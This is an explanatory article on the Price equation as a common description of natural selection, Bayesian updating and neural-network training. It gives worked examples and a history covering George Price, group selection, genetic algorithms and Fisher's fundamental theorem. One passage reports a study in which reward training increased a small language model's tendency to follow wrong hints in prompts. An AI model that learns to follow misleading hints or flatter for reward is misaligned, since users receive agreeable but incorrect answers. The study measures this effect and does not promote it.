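# The Price equation as a common description of natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient learning

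## The equation, and the basic ideas of selection, inference and training

The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary theory that splits the change in the average value of a trait into two parts. One part comes from changes in how common each kind of individual is, and the other from changes in the individuals' own values, as when offspring differ from their parents. George R. Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up genetics in London, introduced it in a short paper, *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), as the genetic application of a mathematics of "selection in general". Researchers have since applied it in epidemiology, community ecology, information theory and cosmology, according to *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020).

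In the boldest extension of the equation, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank argues that it describes a breeding population, a reasoner who revises beliefs by Bayes's rule, and a neural network in training. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, derives Bayesian updating, Newton's method and most commonly used optimizers from the equation. Part of this is easier than it sounds, because the equation is little more than the definition of a change in an average, and anything with a changing average satisfies it. The population and the reasoner fit almost immediately, but the neural network is harder to fit.

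### Types, frequencies and fitness

One example is a population of eight plants that reproduce by cloning themselves. Four have stems level with a mark on a ruler, two are 1 centimetre above it and two are 2 centimetres above it. A type is any group of items we choose to count together, here the plants of one height. The frequency of a type, q, is its share of the population, so the three frequencies are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The trait, θ, is any number we choose to track, here height above the mark (0, 1 or 2 centimetres). The average trait value is the sum of each value times its frequency, which is 0.75 centimetres.

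Suppose each short plant leaves one offspring, each medium plant two and each tall plant four, and the parents then die. Of the 16 plants in the next generation, 4 descend from short parents, 4 from medium ones and 8 from tall ones. The new frequencies, q′, are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Fitness, in its plain sense, is the number of descendants an individual leaves, but it can also count survivors. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, for example, defines an individual's fitness as its births minus its deaths plus one, so a plant with two offspring has a fitness of 3 if it survives and 2 if it dies. The Price equation needs only relative fitness, w, the factor by which a type's share of the whole grows, w = q′/q. Dividing each raw fitness, U, by the average raw fitness, which is 2 among these plants, gives the same numbers. Relative fitness always averages exactly one because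 the shares add up to one both before and after.

| Type | q | θ | U | w | q′ | Δq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Middling | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tall | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | +1/4 |

The formula for w in Frank's 2025 paper divides U by the plain sum of the scores. That sum is 7 here, so the resulting values would average 2/7 instead of 1. The divisor has to be the frequency-weighted mean, as it is in the paper's treatment of Bayes's rule.

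### The derivation

Write a prime for a value after the change, Δ for the difference between after and before, and Σ for a sum over all types. The change in the average trait is, by definition,

Δθ̄ = Σ q′θ′ − Σ qθ.

Each type's new value is its old value plus whatever change it underwent, θ′ = θ + Δθ. Putting that in gives

Δθ̄ = Σ q′θ + Σ q′Δθ − Σ qθ.

Two of these sums contain the old trait values θ, once with the new frequencies and once with the old. Taking them together,

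Δθ̄ = Σ (q′ − q)θ + Σ q′Δθ,

or, with a dot for "multiply item by item and add up",

Δθ̄ = Δq·θ + q′·Δθ.

That is the Price equation. The selection term, Δq·θ, is the change in the average due to changing frequencies, with trait values held fixed. The transmission term, q′·Δθ, is the change due to changes in the trait values themselves. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, points out that the equation is the product rule of calculus, in the form that holds for steps of any size.

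The form in which biologists usually meet the equation takes a few more lines. Let E stand for an average taken with the old frequencies, so that E(θ) = Σ qθ. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they vary together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it comes out positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. Since q′ = qw, the change in a frequency is Δq = q(w − 1), and the selection term becomes

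Δq·θ = Σ qwθ − Σ qθ = E(wθ) − E(θ).

Because E(w) = 1, one may write E(θ) as E(w)E(θ) without altering anything, and then the right-hand side is the covariance of w and θ. The transmission term needs only the substitution q′ = qw, which turns Σ q′Δθ into E(wΔθ). Together,

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

Older papers often use an equivalent form, with raw fitness in place of w and the left side multiplied by mean fitness.

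### The plants, worked through

For the plants, whose offspring are exactly as tall as their parents, the selection term is (−1/4 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) = 0.5. The covariance is also 0.5, because E(wθ) is 1.25 and the old average height is 0.75. Selection alone raises the average height from 0.75 to 1.25 centimetres.

If every offspring is instead 0.1 centimetres shorter than its parent, the selection term is still 0.5, because the shortening does not affect the frequencies. The transmission term is the average of w × (−0.1), which is −0.1 because w averages one. The total change is 0.4 and the new mean height is 1.15 centimetres.

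The transmission term weights each type's loss by its new frequency, which matters when the types change by different amounts. If only the tall lineage shrank, by 0.1, the term would be −0.05, because that lineage makes up half of the offspring. Weighting by the old frequencies would give −0.025 and leave a remainder of −0.025, the product of the change in frequency and the change in height. Price's split includes this remainder in the transmission term. The remainder disappears over very small steps, but over a whole generation it has to be assigned somewhere, so the Price equation is one of several possible exact splits.

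It often helps to write the covariance as a slope times a variance. The variance of height, the average squared distance from the mean, is 11/16 before reproduction. The regression slope of fitness on height is the slope of the straight line that best fits the three pairs of values by least squares, weighting each pair by its frequency. Here the slope is 8/11, so the covariance is 8/11 × 11/16 = 1/2. Relative fitness doubles with each centimetre, so the line can't match it perfectly. The fitted values are about 0.45, 1.18 and 1.91, while the true values are 0.5, 1 and 2. Even though the fit is imperfect, the slope times the variance equals the covariance exactly. Gardner stresses this point against critics who took the equation to assume a linear relation between trait and fitness.

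The comparison with machine learning also starts from the slope-times-variance form. In *Direct From Darwin*, which derives common optimizers from population genetics, Grimmer (2026) interprets the Price equation as population variance multiplied by a selection gradient, but acknowledges that the equation is tautological as a description of evolution.

### What the equation assumes

The derivation requires only a matching between the items before and the items after. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, defines q′ for a given type as the fraction of the later set that derives from that type, whatever the descendants look like. It is easy to mistake this for the frequency of items in the later set that look like that type.

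The choice of matching can make a large difference to what counts as selection. Suppose that half of the tall plants' eight offspring are short, with stems level with the mark, while the other half are tall. The new generation then has eight short plants, four middling and four tall, the same proportions as before. Matching plants by height gives no selection and no transmission. Matching them by descent gives a selection term of 0.5, because the tall parents left the most offspring, and a transmission term of −0.5, because those offspring were on average 1 centimetre shorter than their parents. Both accounts are exact, and both give a total of zero.

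A descendant with two parents can be divided between them in fractional shares. Newcomers are harder to handle, because a plant that blew in from the next field has no row in the table and no value of w. Frank credits Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith with a slightly more general version that allows more kinds of matches between ancestors and descendants.

The derivation of the Price equation does not require genes or reproduction. Demographers, for example, compare the death rates of two countries by matching age groups. Part of the difference comes from one country having more old people, and the rest from different risks of death at the same age. Frank shows that this calculation uses the same algebra as the Price equation, although neither population descends from the other.

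The equation also does not assume that a trait causes the difference in offspring. The tall plants may leave more offspring because height brings them light, or because the good soil that made them tall also feeds their seeds. The selection term is 0.5 in either case. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows the same thing in a small artificial learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Training rewarded a hidden quality of the responses, and some responses also carried a label that had no effect on reward. The label spread during training when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when it was negatively correlated.

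Luck can affect w in much the same way. If hail had flattened the short plants, their w would be low, just as it would be if being short were a real disadvantage. Gardner describes the usual remedy, which is to define fitness as an average over all possible outcomes instead of as the actual outcome. Even then, the equation doesn't predict anything by itself. The plant example supplied the numbers of offspring, and a biologist who wanted to predict them would need a model of how height, light and soil affect growth.

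### The same numbers as a Bayesian update

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising the probabilities assigned to rival hypotheses when evidence arrives. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. To get the posterior, or revised probability, of each hypothesis, one multiplies its prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one.

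For example, a mechanic might assign prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to an engine having zero, one or two worn bearings. The engine then knocks when it starts. The probability of a knock is 0.2 with no worn bearings, 0.4 with one and 0.8 with two. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.4. Dividing each product by 0.4 gives posterior probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

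These are the plants' frequencies after reproduction. The likelihoods are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, as the numbers of offspring were, and only the ratios matter. Dividing each likelihood by the average likelihood of 0.4 gives 0.5, 1 and 2, which are the relative fitnesses. Frank states this match as an equation in which the normalized likelihood, the posterior divided by the prior, and the relative fitness are the same quantity. The mechanic's expected number of worn bearings rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and the selection term accounts for the whole change of 0.5. The transmission term is zero because hearing a knock does not change how many bearings are worn.

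A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, just as a type with no members leaves no offspring. But the offspring frequencies describe 16 individuals that all exist, while the mechanic's fractions describe only uncertainty about how many worn bearings the engine has. The two calculations also usually run in opposite directions. The mechanic knows the likelihoods beforehand and calculates the posterior from them, while a botanist in the field counts plants in two successive years and infers w from the counts. Frank calls these the deductive and inductive uses of the equation, and the identity holds in both.

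### One parameter vector and no population

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, often billions. The parameter vector is the list of those numbers, and the usual symbol for it is again θ. To train the network, one first picks a loss, L, a single number that is large when the network's outputs are bad and small when they are good. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases while the others stay put. Gradient descent takes a small step against those slopes, recalculates them and steps again:

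Δθ = −η∇L.

The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which calculates the loss on a random batch of data at each step and so makes the slopes noisy. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) analyzes this noise and uses this form of the update. Frank prefers to describe performance as increasing, so U is minus the loss. This changes only the signs in gradient descent, but minus a loss is usually negative, so it cannot serve directly as a raw fitness, as counts of offspring or likelihoods can.

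A network with a single parameter shows the difficulty. Suppose the parameter θ is 0.75, the loss is ½(θ − 2)², and the learning rate is 0.4. The slope of the loss is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, so the step is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 and the parameter moves to 1.25. The plants' average height and the mechanic's expected number of worn bearings also moved from 0.75 to 1.25. But the network has only one number before the step and one after it, so nothing has a frequency.

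The Price equation still applies if we treat the parameter as a population of one. Its frequency is 1 before and after the step, and its relative fitness is 1. With only one member, fitness cannot vary, so the covariance is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole step of 0.5. This is the least useful way to apply the equation, because everything that makes training look like selection is in the term for changes other than selection.

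Some optimizers avoid the problem because they score many variant parameter vectors at every step, but ordinary gradient descent keeps only one. To include it, Frank imagines a population of vectors clustered ever more tightly around their mean. In the limit, the regression slopes become gradients and another measure of distance replaces the variance, which leads to his force–metric–bias law.

Soubki and colleagues define a population whose types are pairs of prompt and response. A language model has one parameter vector, but that vector assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt, and a training step raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. For each pair, w is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model produced it, so the transmission term is zero for traits that can be read from the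 text.

They tried this on a small language model, rewarding it for correct answers to multiple-choice sums whose prompts included a hint that was sometimes wrong. The selection terms, added up over 100 updates, closely tracked the model's growing tendency to follow wrong hints. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement is mainly a check on the sampling and the code, but it also shows that one can measure the selection term in a small real model. But the population here consists of the model's possible outputs, while each update acts on the parameters. The equation describes in retrospect how the update changed the outputs' probabilities.

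The slope-times-variance form shows more exactly how selection among the plants differs from training the one-parameter network. The plants' slope of 8/11 and variance of 11/16 were both measurable properties of the population. In the network, the slope comes from calculus and is multiplied by 0.4, a learning rate that an engineer chose.

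## George Price's general theory of selection, 1970 to 1997

Price came to the equation through the problem of how evolution can favour animals that help others to their own detriment. In 1967 he left his job at IBM, moved to London and began reading about evolution in its libraries. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton had already proposed that a gene for helping can spread when the help goes to relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. According to Schwartz's *Death of an Altruist* (2000), Price found Hamilton's mathematics formidable, and in 1968 he worked out a simpler route to the same result. He thought it was too simple to be new, so he took it to the Galton Laboratory at University College London. The statistician Cedric Smith had never seen anything like it, and eighty minutes later Price had an honorary appointment and an office.

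Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967 had each found the covariance term. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, credits Price with the fuller equation, whose transmission term makes the account exact rather than approximate.

The trait in Price (1970) is the frequency of a gene within one individual. In a species with two copies of each gene, a parent has zero, one or two copies of gene A, so θ is 0, 1/2 or 1. A parent with one copy passes it to half its offspring on average, but may by chance pass it to three out of four. That parent's Δθ is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, which belongs to the transmission term. If inheritance is random, these deviations nearly cancel in a large population, and the covariance alone is a good approximation.

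Price was surprised that nobody had noticed such a simple relation, and he blamed notation. Geneticists used subscripts to label kinds of gene, while he used them to label individuals. He also thought that the covariance was hard to see in species with two copies of each gene, and that geneticists would have spotted it long before if humans had four copies. He wrote that the covariance didn't help with numerical calculation but helped a great deal in reasoning about evolution.

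Hamilton soon rebuilt his own theory on the equation. The new version depends on the statistical association between the helper's genes and the recipient's, whatever its source. This association can be negative, and evolution may then favour spite, which is behaviour that harms the animal itself in order to harm another more.

### Selection outside biology

The 1970 paper already contains one example that doesn't involve genes. If a student's chance of passing a course varies with IQ, the covariance gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. The second term accounts for any change in the students' IQs during the course.

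Price took this much further in "The nature of selection", written about 1971 and published in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in 1995, twenty years after his death. Its opening paragraph gives examples of selection that include trial-and-error learning, the rise of Rome, the fortunes of firms and the testing of scientific hypotheses. Another example is recrystallisation, in which impure and irregular crystals dissolve while well-formed ones grow. Price also includes burial, which preserves teeth, stones and pottery better than softer things and leaves jawbones over-represented among the remains of early humans.

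Price called selection theory "a theory waiting to be born" and thought the main obstacle was the lack of a clear definition of selection. He took communication theory as his model. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948, but Ralph Hartley had prepared the way in 1928 by defining information without reference to a message's meaning. Price wanted a definition of selection that was physical in the same way and left out preferences and decisions.

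Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, restate Price's definition of selection for economists. The definition compares an earlier set with a later set whose members correspond to members of the earlier one. Selection occurs when the amounts in the later set depend on the properties of the things in the earlier set. When a shopper picks the best apples, for example, the definition refers only to which apples reach the basket, not to the shopper's preferences.

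*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) retells another of Price's examples, in which a chemist mixes solutions from a row of flasks and takes more from the stronger ones. Suppose the flasks hold 200 millilitres of pure water, 100 millilitres of salt solution at 1 gram per litre and 100 millilitres at 2 grams per litre. The chemist mixes 50, 50 and 100 millilitres from them, respectively. The shares change exactly as the plants' did, and the average concentration rises from 0.75 to 1.25 grams per litre, although nothing has reproduced.

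Gardner points out that a covariance describes selection only if one of the two quantities is relative fitness. Rainfall and temperature, for example, may vary together for a month without anything's share of a population changing.

The apples and the salt solution are cases of what Price called subset selection, because everything in the later set was already in the earlier one. In Darwinian selection, which Hodgson and Knudsen call generative selection, the offspring are new individuals. The equation has the same form for both, but their long-run effects are very different. If a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer every year and the reindeer never breed, the herd's average speed can rise only to the speed of its fastest member. Breeding with imperfect copying can produce reindeer faster than any in the original herd.

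By this distinction, the mechanic's Bayesian update is closer to subset selection, because it only reweights hypotheses that were already on the list.

### Groups and the individuals inside them

Price had put off group selection in 1970 because it needed more complex mathematics. He returned to it in "Extension of covariance selection mathematics" (1972), and the method is to use the equation twice. First let each type be a whole group, with average trait θ_g and relative fitness w_g. The transmission term then contains the changes in the groups' averages. But each of those is itself a change in an average, so the Price equation applies to it as well:

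Δθ̄ = Cov_g(w_g, θ_g) + E_g[Cov_i(w_i, θ_i) + E_i(w_iΔθ_i)].

The subscript g marks a comparison between groups, and i marks a comparison between individuals within one group. All fitnesses are relative to the average of the whole population.

Schwartz gives the example of a virus that scientists released in Australia to kill rabbits. Inside a rabbit, fast-multiplying viruses outbreed slow ones. But they also kill the rabbit sooner, and the mosquitoes that spread the virus do not bite dead rabbits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two rabbits carry ten viruses each, θ is 1 for a slow virus and 0 for a fast one, and offspring are the same kind as their parents.

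| | Rabbit A | Rabbit B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and fast viruses before | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 |
| Offspring per slow virus | 3 | 0 |
| Offspring per fast virus | 4 | 1 |
| Slow and fast viruses after | 24 and 8 | 0 and 8 |
| Share of slow viruses | 0.8 → 0.75 | 0.2 → 0 |
| Relative fitness of the group | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The share of slow viruses falls inside both rabbits but rises overall, from 10 in 20 (0.5) to 24 in 40 (0.6). The between-group selection term is ½(1.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.18, and the within-group selection term is ½(1.6 × −0.05 + 0.4 × −0.2) = −0.08. The last term is zero because the viruses breed true, so the total change is 0.10.

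If we ignore the rabbits and treat the 20 original viruses as one population, the selection term is 0.10 and the transmission term is zero. If we treat the rabbits as the units, selection contributes 0.18 and transmission −0.08. The competition inside each rabbit counts as selection in the first description and as transmission in the second. According to *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, selection acts on whatever carries the index i, and the person writing the equation has to choose what that is. Frank notes that one can expand the last term level by level until nothing changes in transmission.

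He also uses the expansion to derive a result of Hamilton's about the proportion of sons a mother should produce. When offspring mate in the neighbourhood where they were born, brothers compete with one another for mates, and extra sons are partly wasted. The stable proportion of sons is

r* = ½(1 − V_b/V),

where V is the total genetic variance and V_b is the part of it between neighbourhoods. With no variance between neighbourhoods, half the offspring should be sons, and if half the variance lies between them, a quarter should be. The ratio V_b/V also equals the relatedness between neighbours in Hamilton's theory. Group selection and selection among relatives are therefore the same calculation in this case. To get the prediction, Frank had to add a model of how many grandchildren a mother gains from each mix of sons and daughters.

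### Computer search and trial-and-error learning

One of the first uses of the equation outside biology was to study genetic algorithms. These are search programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of digits, make more copies of the ones with better scores, and produce new candidates by mutating the copies or combining parts of two of them. Many researchers explained the algorithms' success by the Schema Theorem, which John Holland published in 1975. A schema is a pattern, such as "1 in the first place and 0 in the third". According to the theorem, short patterns with above-average fitness become more common.

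Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, showed that this says nothing about how well the search is going. He derived the theorem from Price's equation by giving each string a trait value of 1 if it contains the pattern and 0 if it does not. To measure the quality of the search, he changed the trait to 1 for strings that score above some threshold and 0 for the rest. Let φ be the fraction of a pair's offspring that beat the threshold, and w the pair's relative fitness. The fraction of the next generation above the threshold is then

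φ̄ + Cov(φ, w),

where φ̄ is the average of φ over all pairs before selection. A genetic algorithm beats random search at that threshold only if this sum is larger than the fraction of random strings that would pass.

For example, suppose 1% of random strings pass, and half the parent pairs have a w of 1.5 while the other half have 0.5. If 2% of the fitter pairs' offspring pass and none of the less fit pairs' offspring do, φ̄ is 1% and the covariance adds 0.5 percentage points. The total is 1.5%, so the algorithm does better than chance. If 1% of every pair's offspring pass, the covariance is zero and selecting the fitter parents gains nothing, although patterns in those parents still spread, as the Schema Theorem predicts.

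In Altenberg's extreme case, one string scores highly and all the others score equally badly. Once the population contains the good string, its short patterns become more common, but combining it with other strings mostly produces bad ones. Selection helps only if fit parents have fitter offspring, which depends on how the program makes new candidates.

Altenberg illustrates this with a function of two variables that has more than 500 peaks in the region he examines. With small random mutations, candidates easily get stuck on a low peak. But the function ripples at regular intervals of 1/2 in one variable and 1/10 in the other, so he adds mutations that jump by those amounts. A candidate can then move from one ripple to the same point on the next, and most of the peaks no longer trap it. The scoring is unchanged, so the improvement comes from the process that generates offspring, and the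 programmer had to know about the ripples to design it.

In *The Design of Adaptive Systems*, Frank (1997) studies trial-and-error learning, the first of Price's non-biological examples. His main case is a honeybee colony. Some bees scout for flowers more or less at random, and returning foragers dance to direct others to good patches. Frank treats each patch as a type. Its frequency is the share of bees that visit it, and its trait is the nectar each bee brings back. Bees that follow a dance count as offspring.

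In one version of the model, a patch of quality a that attracts a share q of the bees yields √(aq) in total. Suppose there are two patches, of quality 0.8 and 0.2, and 80% of the bees visit the better one. Every bee then brings back 1 unit, which is the highest average the colony can reach. If the patches swap qualities overnight, the 80% bring back 0.5 units each and the other 20% bring back 2 each, so the average falls to 0.8. The selection term is zero, because all the bees did equally well the day before and no dance was more attractive than another, so the whole loss of 0.2 is in the transmission term.

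Some bees do better than others only after the loss, and recruitment can then begin to correct the allocation. Frank concludes that a selective system always lags behind a changing environment. In a steady state, the gain from following successful bees equals the losses from crowding, changes in the patches and scouts landing in poor ones. He calculated the best settings for two cases with ten patches, in which a fifth of the bees scouted. The colonies collected 78% and 93% of the maximum. When the nectar was in only one patch, which was always empty by the next period, the best rule was for bees to avoid the patch where others had just succeeded.

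Selection among bees evens out the average nectar per bee across patches, while the colony does best when one more bee would add the same amount in every patch. These conditions coincide for the square-root formula but not for most others, so selection among bees does not always serve the colony. The Price equation supplied only one condition for the steady state, which was not enough to find how many bees visit each patch, so Frank had to add separate equations for the movement of bees and nectar.

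### Traits that are not numbers, and the theory Price wanted

Many things Price wanted to cover, such as grammar or the shape of a pot, are not naturally numbers. Mann writes each category as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If flowers are red, white or yellow, red is (1, 0, 0), white is (0, 1, 0) and yellow is (0, 0, 1). The average of these lists over a population is the proportion of each colour. If the proportions go from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) because yellow flowers leave more offspring, the selection term is (−1/4, 0, +1/4). If half the offspring of the yellow flowers are then red, the transmission term is (+1/4, 0, −1/4) and the proportions return to their original values.

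The algebra is the ordinary Price equation applied once for each colour, and Altenberg had already used ones and zeros for patterns in the same way. Mann argues for the new form because it draws attention to the whole distribution, which an average can hide. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, loosens a different requirement by letting one thing be the descendant of another to a degree. That should suit cultural change, where it is often unclear which earlier idea a later one came from.

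Researchers have also taken up some of Price's own subjects. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies the equation to linguistics. Hodgson and Knudsen apply Price's definition to firms but leave stones, pottery and books for later work. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the equation to AI systems that design their successors, and finds that the systems' average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

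This is much less than Price hoped for. He had compared his own paper to Hartley's and left the larger step, like Shannon's, to somebody else. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which messages can pass through it with almost no errors, whatever the messages are about. Price's equation is equally general, but neither Altenberg nor Frank obtained a comparable limit on what selection can achieve. Altenberg's condition for beating random search is general, but a programmer still has to find a way of generating offspring that meets it. In 1995 Frank thought the equation was the closest anyone had come to a general theory of selection, and in 1997 he wrote that nobody before him had developed the abstract theory that Price had suggested.

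## Fisher's theorem and the environment term, 1930 to 2026

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It states that the fitness of a species increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation that comes from genes. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. For the next forty years, most geneticists thought it held only in special cases. Price (1972) then showed, in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, that they had misread it.

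### The theorem as geneticists first read it

Most readers took the theorem to be about a population's average fitness. If every type keeps the same raw fitness U from one generation to the next, that reading follows from the Price equation. Let the trait be U itself. The transmission term is then zero, and since w = U/Ū,

ΔŪ = Cov(w, U) = Var(U)/Ū.

The plants had an average of 2 offspring, with a variance of 1.5, so the average should rise by 1.5/2 = 0.75, to 2.75. The new frequencies of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 give that average. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) has the same variance-over-mean term for a constant fitness landscape, plus a term for mutation.

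Fisher's statement uses the variance without the division because he measured fitness as an instantaneous growth rate. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that the usual wording is correct for this rate but wrong for offspring counted over a whole generation.

A variance is never negative, so on this reading average fitness can never fall. With fixed scores, the plants' average would rise from 2.75 to about 3.36 in the next generation and then slowly approach 4, the score of the tall plants. But geneticists soon found models in which average fitness fell, for example because genes interacted. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) presents a simpler objection, using the fossil record. If fitness means population growth and selection always improves it, the sharks and ginkgoes of the Triassic must have multiplied far more slowly than today's, which nobody believes.

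Fisher insisted that the theorem was exact. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, blames much of the confusion on the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who pictured evolution as a population climbing a surface whose height is average fitness. Wright cited Fisher's theorem as giving the speed of the climb. Fisher replied that he had never written about average fitness.

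### Price's reading

Price's solution was that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to natural selection. Fisher had no symbol for this part, so he had to describe it in words, and in most places he left out "produced by Natural Selection". Price also filled several pages with corrections of slips in Fisher's text. He thought the 1958 edition contained both an old version of the derivation and its replacement, one after the other, probably by mistake. But he concluded that the theorem was correct, and as general as Fisher had claimed.

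Ewens later gave a full proof in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection* (1989), and called the quantity in the theorem a partial change. Ewens and Lessard state in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2015) that, when generations do not overlap, the partial change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by the parents' mean fitness.

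Frank derives the split from the product rule in his 2026 article on causal attribution. Take an organism with one copy of each gene, and let x_i be 1 if it carries variant i and 0 if it doesn't. Then fit a straight-line formula for fitness by least squares:

w = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error.

The coefficient b_i is the average effect of variant i, the extra fitness that goes with carrying it when the other variants stay the same. The errors average zero, and the average of x_i is the variant's frequency, p_i. Mean fitness is therefore w̄ = b·p, where p₀ = 1 goes with the constant. After a generation both lists may be different, and

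Δw̄ = b′·p′ − b·p = b·Δp + p′·Δb.

Frank sets the first generation's mean fitness to one. The second generation's fitness has to be measured on the same scale, because fitness relative to each generation's own mean would average one in both.

Fisher's theorem is about b·Δp alone. By the Price equation, Δp_i is Cov(x_i, w), so b·Δp is the covariance between fitness and the fitted values. Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with fitted values, so this covariance equals the variance of the fitted values, which is the additive genetic variance. Any change in the average effects, whatever its cause, is included in the environment term, p′·Δb.

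### How gene interactions become environment

Price found one feature of this scheme odd, and an invented example shows why. Two genes, A and B, each have a variant that gives full protection against the same disease, so having both variants is no better than having one.

| Protective variants | Frequency | Fitness | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A only | 1/4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
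| B only | 1/4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Organisms with protective A have an average fitness of 1.2 and those without it 0.8, so its average effect is 0.4. The figures for B are the same. Selection raises the frequency of each variant from 0.5 to 0.6. The first term is therefore 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for each gene, or 0.08 in total, which is also the variance of the fitted values.

The change in mean fitness depends on how the organisms reproduce. If they clone themselves, 10% of the next generation has neither variant, mean fitness rises from 1 to 1.12, and the environment term is +0.04. If mating shuffles the two genes completely, 16% has neither variant, mean fitness rises to 1.072, and the environment term is −0.008. The climate, food and disease are the same in both cases, but Fisher still counted the difference as environmental because he treated the other genes as part of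 a gene's environment.

Frank's explanation is that selection passes changes in gene frequency directly to the next generation, whereas mating breaks up combinations of genes. That reason disappears for clones, which inherit the whole combination. We can then treat each type as if it were a single gene, with frequency q and average effect U, and the split becomes

ΔŪ = Δq·U + q′·ΔU.

This is the Price equation with the score as the trait, so for clones Fisher's environment term is simply the transmission term for U.

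### Crowding

Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, explained the two terms through a model of how many eggs birds lay. Their version needs no regression. Call the old environment E and the new one E′, and write W̄′|E for the mean fitness that the new population would have in the old environment. Then

ΔW̄ = (W̄′|E − W̄|E) + (W̄′|E′ − W̄′|E).

The first bracket compares the new population with the old one under the old conditions. The second compares the new population under the old and new conditions.

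For the plants, the first bracket is the rise from 2 to 2.75. But the share of tall plants has risen from a quarter to a half, and tall plants shade their neighbours. Suppose this shading lowers the scores from (1, 2, 4) to (1, 1.5, 3), where the short plants keep their score of 1 because they tolerate shade. The second bracket is (1/4 × 0) + (1/4 × −0.5) + (1/2 × −1) = −0.625. Average fitness is then 2.125, so the shading cancels most of the gain.

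One could also measure selection under the new scores, which would give a gain of 0.5 and an environmental loss of 0.375. The total is the same, but Fisher used the old scores, so his selection term includes an improvement that selection's own success then partly cancels. Price wrote that selection improves a species' fitness "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier".

Fisher expected the two terms to nearly cancel in the long run. A population that kept growing would overrun the world and one that kept shrinking would die out, so average growth has to stay near zero. He called the second term the deterioration of the environment. Kokko thinks this phrase misleads people into picturing bad weather when the main cause is better competitors.

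In one of her examples, an old strain and a new strain share a place that can hold only two million individuals, and each starts with a million. The new strain grows to 1,259,260 while the old one shrinks to 740,740, so the new strain is 1.7 times as fit. Once it has taken over, each individual can only replace itself, and mean fitness is 1, as it was before the new strain appeared. Evolution has produced a gain in mean fitness of 0.7 in the old environment and a loss of 0.7 from the change of environment.

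Something similar happens in a long-running experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which had reached 73,500 generations when Kokko wrote. Every day the researchers move 1% of each population to fresh food, and they regularly freeze samples that they can later thaw. Evolved bacteria generally outnumber their thawed ancestors when the two grow together. But when each grows alone, the evolved bacteria produce fewer, larger cells than the ancestors do, so counting cells in separate flasks would not reveal the adaptation.

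### Keeping up with a moving optimum

Fisher wrote down an equation for the total change as well:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

Here M is mean fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C represents crowding. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) replaced the fixed W and D with a model of a population whose ideal trait value moves steadily.

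In an example of his model with invented numbers, the best height for a plant rises by 0.1 centimetres a year, the genetic variance in height is 1, and fitness falls by d²/20 for a plant d centimetres from the best height. The population eventually stays 1 centimetre behind the best height. Selection then adds 0.01 a year to mean fitness, and the change in the best height subtracts 0.01. If the best height changes faster, the population lags further behind and becomes smaller, but mean growth still settles at zero.

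Grafen's equation also includes a gain in mean fitness that Fisher's omits. Selection against plants that are too tall or too short narrows the spread of heights, which raises mean fitness even when the average height doesn't change. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of selection that pushes a trait in one direction.

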